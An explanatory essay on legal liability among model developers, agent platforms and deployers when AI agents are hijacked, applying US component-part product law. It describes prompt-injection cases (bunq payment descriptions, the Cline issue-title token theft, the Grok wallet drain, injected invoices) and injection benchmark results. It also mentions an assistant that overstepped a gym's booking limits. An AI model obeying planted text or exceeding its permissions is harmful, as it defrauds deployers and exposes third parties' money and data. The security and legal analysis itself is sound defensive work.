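# Who is liable when an AI agent is hijacked: model developers, agent platforms and deployers

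## How an AI agent is built and what happens when it is hijacked

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or changing a file, often without a person approving each step. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program that its developer has trained on a very large body of writing to take in text and produce text in reply. Businesses use agents for bookkeeping, customer support, programming and purchasing. Because an agent acts on what it reads, an outsider can sometimes steer it by planting instructions in that text. Security specialists call the planted text a prompt injection, and an agent that carries out the instructions is a hijacked agent.

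The losses can be large, and the attacker is often unknown, abroad or penniless, so the victim seeks compensation from the firms that made and ran the agent. Usually one firm trains the model, another builds the software around it and a third deploys the agent, and each can blame the others. Courts have long dealt with products that several firms assemble from parts, such as cars and industrial machines, and the rules from those cases are the closest existing law for agents.

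Hijacking differs from an agent going wrong by itself. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that, with no attacker involved, had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. In a hijacking, a criminal's act comes between the firms' conduct and the loss, which complicates every claim.

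### The parties, in the order of assembly

An AI agent consists of a language model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and planning workflows, according to six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Different firms usually supply these parts.

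An AI agent is built on a model trained and supplied by a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts and file access, and twenty researchers spent two weeks using and attacking them. According to the paper, the developer shapes an agent through training and system-wide limits, while the person who runs it shapes it through written instructions, tool permissions and settings. How readily a model acts on a stranger's instruction therefore depends first on its developer's training. But the developer seldom knows which bank accounts or files a buyer will connect to the model. It has even less control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run a copy on their own machines. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with published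 weights.

The agent platform is the firm that supplies the software connecting the model to tools, memory and permissions. One example of this software is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that Shapira and colleagues used for their agents. It connects a model of the user's choice to messaging channels, a lasting memory, a scheduler and tools. The platform decides how an incoming email reaches the model, which permission settings exist and what their defaults are, whether the software can hold a payment until a person confirms it, and what is logged. By default, an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can reach all the files, credentials and services on that machine. The six agencies advise agent developers to build in points of human control, filter incoming text for planted instructions, keep permissions to the minimum and record the agent's actions by default.

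Other firms make the tools and connectors. A tool is a function the agent can use, such as a bank's payment service, and a connector links the agent to an outside system such as a mailbox. Their makers control what a tool will accept and how they describe it to the model. Both choices matter because a tool can send text back to the model, including planted text, and agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) treats firms that offer such links as a separate layer of the market, alongside firms that supply models and those that offer agents.

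The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work and gives it access to accounts and data. The deployer picks the task, chooses among the permission settings the platform offers, decides which actions need a person's approval, and is best placed to read the logs while the agent is running. The six agencies use an imagined purchasing agent to show how this goes wrong. Its owner gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its authority, which the attacker lacks, for the attacker.

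Finally, the user is the person who gives the agent its everyday requests, such as a clerk in the deployer's accounts office or one of the deployer's customers. Users have the least control, because they only word the requests and click "approve" where the deployer has left that step to them.

One firm often fills more than one of these roles. A model developer that sells a finished agent is also an agent platform, and if it runs that agent in its own offices, it is a deployer too. A firm's liability depends on what it did, whatever it calls itself. Responsibility can also be hard to prove. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that when several agents share a task, such as approving payments, scattered logs make it hard to find which part or design choice caused a bad result. A victim who has to show whose part failed may depend on records that only the platform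 or the deployer holds.

### How planted text becomes a loss

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any fetched material as a single sequence of text. People tell a command from a quotation by knowing who is speaking, but a model has to infer the difference from the text and sometimes gets it wrong.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) of the security firm Blue41 describe a test attack on the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. When a customer asks for an overview of recent payments, the assistant fetches the payment records and passes them to a language model to summarise. Those records include a description field, which anyone sending the customer money can fill in. The testers sent €0.02 with a crafted description. When the customer next asked for recent transactions,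 the model treated the description as an instruction, and the assistant delivered a convincing fraudulent message inside the bank's own app. The attacker needed no access to the customer's phone and no malicious software. Engineers call this an indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in fetched material, not in what the user types.

The risk with the bunq assistant was what it would tell the customer. An agent with tools can do more damage because it can also act. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read. During an ordinary task, the platform's software passes them to the model with the rest of the input. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives details such as a payee, an account number and an amount. The platform checks the call against the agent's permissions and passes it on, and the tool carries it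 out with the deployer's credentials. To the bank, this looks like a payment that the account holder ordered.

At each stage, a different party could have stopped the attack: the developer by training the model better, the platform by adding a filter or requiring confirmation, and the deployer by giving the agent less access. None of these defences is complete. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the vendor's head, Mick McNeil, as conceding that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". So in most cases several firms will have failed to do something that might have helped, and much of the legal argument is about which of them are liable for that failure.

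### Two hijackings from 2026

Cline makes an AI agent for programmers. It used another agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests that anyone could post on its public project page. According to a post on the grith.ai blog, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), an attacker put an instruction in the title of one of these reports or requests, the sorting agent carried it out, and the attacker obtained Cline's publishing token, which lets its holder release new versions of Cline's software.

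Cline's security notice, carried by the public vulnerability database OSV, describes what happened next. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used the stolen token to publish a version of Cline's program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. According to the blog post, there were about 4,000 downloads in between. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the harm was mild by the standards of such attacks, but it was installed without the owners' consent, and a more harmful program could have been distributed the same way.

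In its notice, Cline blames the stolen token. The link back to the planted title comes from the blog post and from security researchers. One of them, Adnan Khan, had described the weakness and tested it on a copy of Cline's project, according to a statement by Khan reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI. The roles overlap as described above. Anthropic was the model developer, while Cline both deployed the sorting agent and made software for its own customers. The people whose machines received the extra program had never dealt with the sorting agent.

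In the second case, an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI. The wallet came from Bankr, a service that lets people hold and trade cryptocurrency by posting messages on the social network X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. In May 2026 the attacker found a digital membership token in the wallet, or put one there, which seems to have widened the wallet's power to make transfers. The attacker then posted a coded message on X, which Grok and Bankr's agent between them turned into a transfer to the attacker. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at roughly $150,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026),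 an entry in that intergovernmental body's list of AI incidents, puts it at $150,000 to $200,000.

Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money. About 80 percent of the money came back, and the rest was in dispute. Bankr has an interest in this version of events. If it is right, xAI supplied the chatbot, Bankr supplied the wallet and the power to spend from it, and nobody at either firm had decided that Grok should be able to move money, so nobody had knowingly taken on the deployer's role.

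Criminals have also begun to target ordinary company payments. On 22 October 2026 the email-security firm Sublime Security observed fake invoices containing instructions for email agents, hidden from human readers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the invoices were for about $88,000 and usually went to a financial controller, and that the senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target companies. These were attempts, but a successful one would look much like the following invented case.

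### The case of D, P, M and C

D is a business that runs an accounts agent to read and pay invoices. The agent runs on platform P, to which D pays $60,000 a year, and P uses a model from developer M. D has no contract with M. A supplier's invoice arrives by email with an instruction planted in it, and the agent carries it out. The agent sends $400,000 of D's money to a thief. It erases files belonging to C, a customer of D, and C spends $90,000 restoring them. It also copies the personal records of 3,000 people and passes them to the thief, who cannot be found.

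The three losses fall on different people. D has lost money from its own account, with no physical damage. C lost data and paid to get it back because of an agent that C did not choose and may not have known about. The 3,000 people have so far lost control of their information, and some may later lose money to fraud. Only the first two losses have a dollar figure, and together they come to $490,000, a little over eight years of D's fees to P.

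M has a contract with P, P with D, and D with C. No contract connects D to M, or C to P or M, and the 3,000 people probably have none with anyone except perhaps D. Several facts that would decide a real lawsuit are open: whether P offered a setting that holds large payments until a person approves them, whether D had turned it off, what M had told P about injections, and how well M's model resisted them compared with others on the market.

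### The legal terms

A contract creates duties between the people who made it, and as a rule only they can enforce it. Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on an agreement, from careless driving to the sale of dangerous goods. D can therefore sue P if P broke their contract, but D's claim against M and C's claim against P or M have to rest on tort.

Most tort claims allege negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product is liable for the harm the product causes, however careful the seller was. Gabison and Xian note that in the United States an injured person can bring a product claim against any company in the supply chain, so the maker of a part may face a claim over a finished product it never saw.

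A product can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design in a particular unit, as when one buyer receives a corrupted copy of the software. A design defect is a danger built into every unit that a reasonable design would have reduced or avoided. D might argue that P's software had a design defect if it let an agent send $400,000 to an unknown account with no check. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a danger, such as the risk that text in an incoming email can take control of the agent. The line between strict liability and negligence is not sharp, because courts often judge a design by comparing it with the available alternatives, which is close to asking whether the designer took care. Software also has features of both a product and a service, and harm from a service usually leads to a negligence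 claim, so it is unclear whether strict liability applies.

American tort law is mostly state law, built up by judges case by case, and it varies from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises the case law in Restatements, which are sets of numbered rules with comments and examples. Its 1998 Restatement on products liability includes a section on suppliers of parts. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, and a court may adopt some sections and not others.

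## When the maker of a part answers for the finished product

In American law, the maker of a motor or a control box is usually not liable when the machine containing it injures someone. Section 5 of the Restatement on products liability sets out this rule and its exceptions. A model developer facing a claim over a hijacked agent will rely on the rule early, because the developer has usually sold one part of a product that another firm finished.

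### Section 5 and the reasons for it

Section 5 makes a business that sells or distributes components liable for harm to people or property in two situations. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the second, the component is sound, but the seller substantially participated in integrating it into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A claimant who relies on the second situation has to prove every part of it, so showing that a developer helped a customer and that the customer's agent later caused a loss is not enough.

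Under comment a to the rule, it would be unjust and inefficient to hold the seller of a sound part liable merely because another firm used it in a way that made the finished product dangerous. The seller would have to inspect a product it did not help develop, and would need enough expertise to review the decisions of the business already responsible for it.

The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) quotes comment a and cites similar reasoning from earlier judges. A federal appeals court objected that liability would force suppliers to hire machine designers to examine systems they had no part in developing. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania thought the burden on parts makers and on innovation outweighed the benefit of giving claimants "an additional pocket to look to for recovery". That remark is directly relevant to hijacked agents, because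 the model developer is often the richest firm a claimant can sue.

### A sound press in a dangerous line

McArthur Davis worked at a Sharp factory in Memphis that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had supplied six metal presses for the production line. Each had a light curtain, an infrared beam across the front that stops the line when anything breaks it. Another company, Orii, drew the layout of the line to Sharp's specifications and supplied the master control panel. In that layout, a robot that unloaded finished parts stood inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain off. In September 1996 Davis reached between the posts of that curtain, which was off, to remove a scrap of metal. A colleague restarted the line from the master panel, and the press crushed his hand. He lost three fingers and half of his thumb.

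Davis settled with Orii. A federal trial judge then ruled for Komatsu, finding that the presses were not unreasonably dangerous when they left its factory. Davis's own expert had conceded that he was criticizing the line, not the press as a separate machine. The federal appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law had a component rule and, if so, what its limits were. The state court said that every court presented with the issue had adopted the rule. It adopted section 5 and left Komatsu's liability to the federal judges.

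Two older Tennessee cases in the opinion help show how a part maker's knowledge affects its liability. In one, a manufacturer sold a furnace knowing how the buyer planned to install it. The installation left an open pit, and a worker fell in. The court ruled for the manufacturer because the buyer had designed the installation. In the other, a lumber supplier was not held strictly liable when bleachers collapsed, because it had not known what the wood was for and had not recommended the poor grade that the buyer used. So knowing a buyer's plans does not by itself make a supplier liable, but a supplier who recommends the wrong part for a known purpose has a weaker defense.

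The light curtain has a close counterpart in agents. Suppose a developer trains its model to ask the user before making an irreversible payment, and a platform runs the agent overnight with software that answers "yes" automatically. The platform's setup has disabled the developer's safeguard, so the developer is in Komatsu's position and the platform is in Orii's.

### How much help counts as participation

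Comment e, which the Tennessee Supreme Court also adopted, lists three examples of substantial participation. The assembler may ask the part maker to design a component specifically for the finished product, or to help change the product's design so that the component fits. Or the part maker may play a substantial role in deciding which component best suits the product. A seller does not substantially participate by simply designing a component to the buyer's specifications, or by only providing technical services or advice about the component.

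*Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, decided by the Texas Court of Appeals in 2004, concerned how far a part maker's advice can make it liable for the finished product. Shannon Henry worked at an Alcoa aluminium plant on a machine that wound up scrap metal. Toshiba had made the inverter that controlled the speed of the winder's motor. Alcoa or its contractor had built the control panel, which had a single switch that signalled slow when closed and fast when open. If the switch failed to close, the inverter therefore received a command for full speed. The winder had already started fast without warning ten to twelve times when it did so again and startled Henry, who caught his clothing in hydraulic lines and fell.

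A jury awarded $430,610. The Henrys argued that Toshiba had participated in the design by supplying a 46-page manual, with wiring diagrams, and a free telephone number for questions. The Texas Court of Appeals held that, as a matter of law, a generic installation manual for a product with many uses was not sufficient participation. The inverter could run a fan, a conveyor, a water pump or a rock crusher. The Henrys' expert accepted that the manual did not explain how to design a switch panel and that Alcoa could have built its panel in a way that avoided the accident.

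The court also held that a part maker need not add a safety feature that only one buyer's use of the part requires. It cited a Missouri case in which a tram lurched and threw a passenger into a lake. There, the firm that had sold the tram's control box, brake and gearbox owed no duty to add an independent safety mechanism, because the builder had not invited it to help design the rest of the tram.

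The Toshiba case helps model developers. The inverter could not distinguish a broken switch from a genuine command, just as a model sometimes cannot distinguish planted text from its user's request. In both cases, the part responds to a bad signal that arrives through a system another firm designed. But the comparison depends on the model being sound. Toshiba's inverter responded to the signal as Toshiba intended, whereas a developer does not intend its model to obey a thief. If a claimant shows that this weakness makes the model itself defective, the claimant does not need to prove participation.

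### Foreseeing the danger is not enough

Every large model developer knows that customers connect models to mailboxes and payment systems, and that attackers plant instructions in text the models read. A claimant will argue that a firm should be liable for losses it can foresee. The California Supreme Court's decision in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) is the strongest authority against that argument.

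Crane and Warren sold valves and pumps for Navy warships in the 1940s. The Navy insulated the equipment with asbestos and later replaced the asbestos seals inside it, using material from other suppliers. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967 and died of an asbestos-related cancer about forty years later. The California Supreme Court held that neither company was liable, in strict liability or in negligence, so a claimant in California cannot avoid the ruling's limits by suing a part maker for negligence instead. Under the ruling, a manufacturer is liable for harm from another firm's product only if its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. The court said that foreseeable harm alone was not enough. It reasoned that Crane and Warren had no influence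 over what the Navy bought, and that users would be overwhelmed with warnings if every manufacturer had to warn about every product used near its own.

The opinion also discusses an earlier California case in which an appeals court let a claim against a part maker go to trial. The manufacturer had built a shaker bin for one particular spot in a factory, under the factory's exposed rotating shaft. The bin's designer had visited the site but never noticed the shaft, and a worker cleaning the bin caught her arm in the shaft. Neither the bin nor the shaft was defective on its own, but the court allowed the claim because the danger came from their closeness and the manufacturer had designed the bin for that place. AI agents often pose a similar hazard. A mailbox connector, a payment tool and a model may each work as intended, but joining them can allow a stranger's email to lead to a transfer.

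In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court went further than the California court had on similar facts. Two Navy veterans had developed cancer after working near pumps, blowers and turbines. The manufacturers had delivered much of this equipment "bare metal", without the asbestos it needed to work, which the Navy added later. The justices held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires an added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. Like the California judges, they rejected a test of foreseeability alone.

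The decision governs only maritime cases. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, urged courts elsewhere to keep the traditional rule, under which a manufacturer must warn only about its own product. He asked when a part counts as "required" rather than preferred, and whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat.

If a court on land did follow the majority, the agent platform would be more exposed to liability than the model developer. Software like OpenClaw does nothing useful until somebody adds a model, and its maker knows that models sometimes follow planted instructions. Its position is close to that of a company whose pump cannot run without asbestos. A model, by contrast, works well without a payment tool. The Supreme Court observed that the maker of a part may know only that the part could end up in any number of products, but it did not rule out that such a maker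 might sometimes have to warn too. The decision creates a duty to warn but does not require anyone to redesign a product.

### Google and the Character.AI lawsuit

A federal court has applied section 5 to the technology behind a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to characters on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with the company's two founders and Google. One of her claims against Google was that it had made a component of the app.

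In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Garcia alleged that the company's founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public. They left in 2021 and started Character Technologies. According to the complaint, the model underlying the app "was invented and initially built at Google", and Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its development. The complaint alleged that from May 2023 Google also supplied the cloud computing and specialised chips on which the company's model ran, and that the app would not have been a product without them. Garcia further alleged that in August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's model and rehired the founders.

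Google replied that none of its proprietary parts were in the app and that it had not taken part in any integration. The judge agreed that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged more than that, and the judge held that Google's "considerable level of involvement", if proved, supported the theory that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The judge contrasted this with an earlier Florida case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That court found no substantial participation, because most components are designed to work inside something larger. Garcia also alleged the remaining elements, that the model's human-like manner made the app defective and that the defect caused her son's death.

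The reasoning on participation is open to attack. Under comment e, a part maker does not participate merely by providing technical services, and computing power looks like such a service. The app could not have run without Google's chips, but this shows only that the chips were necessary, as bolts are to a car. A claim that Google engineers had helped decide how the characters should behave would have fitted section 5 better. Elsewhere in the order, on whether Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing, the judge noted that Google had tailored its services to that company's needs. That is probably the better ground for treating those services as more than generic.

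The stage of the case matters even more, because Google had asked the court to dismiss the claim before anyone had produced evidence. At that stage the judge must accept the claimant's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they make a plausible claim. The order therefore established that a supplier of AI technology can face a claim as a component maker under Florida law if the facts support it, but not that Google had supplied a component, that the app was defective or that any defect caused the death. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

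No court tested that denial, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In late February, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as pending. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's order on untested allegations, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

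### From bare model to finished agent

Model developers do business with agent builders in several ways, and their exposure under section 5 depends on how much of the agent they design. In each of the following arrangements, the model itself is assumed to be sound.

In the simplest arrangement, bare access, the customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and receives text in reply, and the developer publishes documentation and answers support questions. This is similar to Toshiba's manual and telephone line, and a court that followed the Texas decision would find no participation. A general-purpose model has even more uses than an inverter. The developer's knowledge that some customers were building payment agents would not matter much either, since the furnace maker in Tennessee also knew its customer's plans. A developer that publishes its model's weights and has no further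 contact with the people who download them is even less involved in the design of any particular agent.

One reason for the rule is weaker when a developer runs the model on its own servers. The California Supreme Court excused the valve and pump makers partly because manufacturers generally have no continuing relationship with each other, and so cannot press each other to make things safer. A developer that hosts its model deals with the customer every day, and can update the model, set conditions of use and cut off a customer who ignores them. Hosting the model does not amount to designing the customer's product, but the continuing relationship is an argument for changing the rule, or for a negligence claim in a state that does not follow California.

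The case is harder if the developer also supplies a software kit for building agents, with a ready-made template for an accounts agent. The template reads the company inbox, passes each email to the model, and gives the model a payment tool that requires no approval by default. The developer would argue that the kit is a manual in another form, that it serves thousands of customers, and that any of them could have changed the default. The claimant would answer that the Texas court relied on the fact that Toshiba's manual did not show anyone how to design the switch panel, whereas the template is itself the design. If a customer copies it unchanged, the developer has decided how email and payments connect.

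The claimant has the stronger argument when the template is specific and the customer used it unchanged. A kit that offers only general building blocks, or one whose connections the customer changed, is much closer to the inverter. Some cases fall in between, such as a template that the developer labels as a demonstration but a customer puts to work anyway. None of the decisions above involved a part maker that shipped a complete working design with its part, so neither side could be sure of winning.

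When the developer sends its own engineers to build the agent with the customer, comment e applies almost word for word, because the customer has invited the part maker to design something specifically for the finished product or to change the product so that the part fits. Under the shaker-bin case, overlooking the danger may be no defence. An engineer who connects the model to a customer's mailbox and bank account without considering that an invoice could contain malicious instructions is in a similar position to the bin's designer, who visited the factory but overlooked the shaft.

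Even so, the presence of the developer's staff does not by itself make the developer liable. A Komatsu technician installed the presses at Sharp's factory, and the trial judge still ruled for Komatsu. If the engineers only get the connection working, or adjust the model to a specification that the customer wrote, the developer can rely on the exclusions in comment e. The useful evidence will be ordinary project records showing who proposed letting the agent make payments, who decided that payments below some amount needed no approval, and who chose to give the model unfiltered incoming email.

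Finally, the developer may sell a finished agent of its own. The component rule does not protect it then, because it is the final assembler. It answers for the design of the whole agent, including the permissions and the approval steps. It may also answer for parts it bought, because the California Supreme Court confirmed in the asbestos case that strict liability covers injuries traceable to a defective component from another supplier. A developer that sells both bare access to a model and finished agents built on it can therefore be a part maker towards one customer and an assembler towards another.

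### Where M and P stand

As far as the invented case shows, M only sold P access to its model, so on the participation ground it would probably owe nothing towards D's $400,000 or C's $90,000. That could change if M's engineers had helped P design the accounts agent, if P had built the agent from M's template, or if M's staff had recommended a cheaper and more easily fooled model, knowing that the agent would read strangers' invoices and pay them. Under comment e, a substantial role in choosing the component counts as participation, and the lumber supplier in Tennessee escaped liability partly because it had made no such recommendation.

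P is harder to classify, because an agent platform can be both a part maker and an assembler. In relation to M, P is clearly the assembler, since it chose M's model, connected it to tools and memory, and decided how an email reaches it. In relation to D, P's role depends on what it sold. If P sold a ready-made accounts agent, and D only entered its bank details and set a few limits, then P sold the finished product. If P sold a general toolkit, and D's staff wrote the instructions, chose the tools and decided what the agent could do alone, then D did the work that Alcoa did on its control panel, and P can claim to be the maker of a sound part.

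Most platforms probably fall between the two, which puts them closest to Orii, the company that drew the press line to Sharp's specifications. Because Orii settled, no judge decided whether it was liable, and both sides could use its role to support their case. A platform that arranges the mailbox, the model and the payment tool has taken part in the integration far more than Toshiba did with a manual. The platform would reply that it followed the customer's wishes, but that reply is weak when thousands of customers receive the same arrangement, since none of them specified it.

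Suppose now that P offered a setting that holds large payments for approval and that D switched it off. P would say that D disabled the safety device. The Komatsu case suggests looking at why it was off. At Sharp's plant, the curtain was off because the layout required it, not because someone had been careless. If P's agent could not do the job P sold it for while the hold was on, for instance because every scheduled payment failed unless a clerk was waiting at the screen, the design is in question. If the hold worked smoothly and D found it tedious, P has a much better answer to D. C, who had no say in D's settings, could still argue that P should not have made the hold so easy to remove. But the hold concerned payments and C lost files, so the relevant design question for C's claim is whether the agent needed the power to delete a customer's data in order to pay an invoice.

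The discussion above covers who is liable for a defective product, but not whether stolen money and lost files are property damage covered by section 5. D's claim in particular may fail on that ground, whatever P's role.

### Five factors for AI suppliers

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that the component rule is hard to apply to AI because it assumes that the part remains distinguishable from the product after assembly, whereas later uses of general-purpose AI change what the developer supplied. This objection has some merit, but less for most agents than it first appears. A customer that trains the model further on its own data does alter the part, but one that only sends it instructions leaves the weights unchanged and is closer to Alcoa sending signals to the inverter.

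In *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), published in the Journal of Tort Law, the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila draws on component law to propose a more flexible approach. When harm involves an AI system with many suppliers, courts would consider the parties' relative expertise, the point in the system's life at which safety measures are most efficient, the context of deployment, whether component suppliers should foresee specific uses and risks, and how far each party participated in the outcome that caused the harm. In the invented case, these factors support different conclusions.

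Expertise favours holding M liable, at least in part. In the older cases the assembler was usually the expert, such as the Navy with its warships, and a valve supplier could sensibly defer to it. With agents the relationship is often reversed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers of the most capable models generally have more technical expertise and resources than the firms that build on them, though those firms better understand the particular use. M probably knows more than P about how often its model obeys planted text, and far more than D. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that users know best what they will do with a system but may know nothing of weaknesses further back in the chain. The worry in comment a, that a part maker would have to acquire the assembler's expertise, is therefore weaker for M than it was for Komatsu, although examining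 every customer's agent would be as heavy a burden as ever.

The most efficient stage for a safety measure depends on the measure. Training M's model once to resist injections better would protect every agent that uses it, and *Regulating AI Agents* gives other examples of risks that are easier to deal with in the model than in each product. But a rule in P's software that holds any large payment to a new account would have saved D's $400,000 even if M's model had obeyed the thief completely. That rule would not have protected C's files or the 3,000 personal records, which needed tighter limits on what the agent could open, delete and send. In this case, the cheapest precautions were in P's software and D's settings.

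The context of deployment also weighs against P and D, who knew that the agent would read mail from strangers while it had access to a bank account. M may have known only that P made business software.

The proposal and the case law differ most on foreseeability. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer cannot predict the particular error a model will make, and a user cannot predict the particular steps an agent will take.

 

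*Acting with AI* also reports that some scholars think it is enough to foresee the general kind of failure. On that view M is in a weak position, because prompt injection is a well-known attack and payment agents are a well-known use. Under the California asbestos decision, though, such foresight does not make a part maker liable unless the maker also contributed substantially to the harm or to the dangerous combination. A court that gave foreseeability significant weight on its own would be changing the component rule, at least in states that follow California.

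Section 5 also considers participation, but the Restatement is concerned with participation in the design, while the article refers to participation in the outcome. That wording is wide enough to include conduct after the sale, such as M's failure to act on reports of a successful attack or P's failure to notice an unusual transfer in its logs. This breadth would suit agents, whose suppliers often remain involved for as long as the agent runs.

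Taken together, the factors would place most of the responsibility on P and some on D, and would expose M mainly because of its expertise. Section 5 alone treats P similarly but holds M liable only if its model was defective. The factors are more flexible, but P and M could not tell in advance how a judge would weigh M's superior knowledge against P's superior control. Gorsuch's complaint in the maritime case that tests with many parts destroy predictability applies here too.

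*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests a simpler rule, under which whoever controls a layer of an AI system is liable when that layer fails. A contract or label that names the deployer as owner of the whole system would not make the deployer responsible for layers it cannot control. This rule is easier to apply than the five factors when only one layer has failed. In D's case, the model, the platform and the permissions all failed to prevent the theft, so a court would still have to divide the loss among M, P and D.

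## Whether a model that can be hijacked is defective

Under section 5, a model developer is liable for a loss caused by a defect in its model, even if the developer did not help build the agent. M only sold P access to its model, so its main risk is a claim that the model's tendency to follow planted text is a defect. A claimant would call this a design defect, because every copy of the model has the same weakness.

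### The two tests for a bad design

American courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if the danger in the design outweighs the benefits. California lets a claimant rely on either, as its Supreme Court noted in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), an asbestos case. The 1998 Restatement does not accept consumer expectations as a separate test. It requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, as do many states. Consumer expectations can still influence the weighing of risks and benefits, and the Restatement allows for the possibility that a design is so "manifestly unreasonable"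 that the claimant need not offer an alternative.

The consumer expectations test is a better ground for suing P than for suing M. In *Johnson v. United States Steel Corp* (2015), the California Court of Appeal explained that the test suits cases where a product fails to meet the minimum safety that ordinary users commonly assume. For a specialised product, its users' assumptions are the ones that count. D's bookkeeper would assume that an accounts agent does not send $400,000 to a stranger because of instructions in an invoice, and a jury could agree without hearing from an engineer.

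The direct users of M's model, however, are software firms such as P, and they have been amply warned. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (Willison, 2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In December 2025 OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, Anthropic warns that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. P could hardly say that it expected immunity. It could say that it expected M's model to be about as resistant as competing models, but that argument compares designs, so it belongs under the risk-benefit test.

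On that test, the claim against M requires that the weakness lay in the model rather than in the way P built it into the agent, that a reasonable, safer design was available to M, and that this design would have prevented the loss.

M could also argue that its model is not a product, since the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property and P reaches the model over the internet. If that argument succeeded, P could claim negligence instead, but would need much the same evidence about what M could have done better.

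### How often current models obey planted text

Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, tests how well models resist injection. It built 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen, and selected 1,804 contest attacks that worked well across different models. The attacks try to make the agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. These harms include all three losses in D's case.

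Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an attacker with one try at Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and that the chance of at least one success in fifteen tries was 1.0 percent. After fifteen tries, the figure was 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from any other company, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others.

These comparisons are useful but inexact. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards aimed specifically at injection, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. Anthropic left out older models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. Gray Swan did the testing, but Anthropic chose to publish the comparison, in which its own models came first. Anthropic has since released a successor (Anthropic,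 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figures describe a model one version old.

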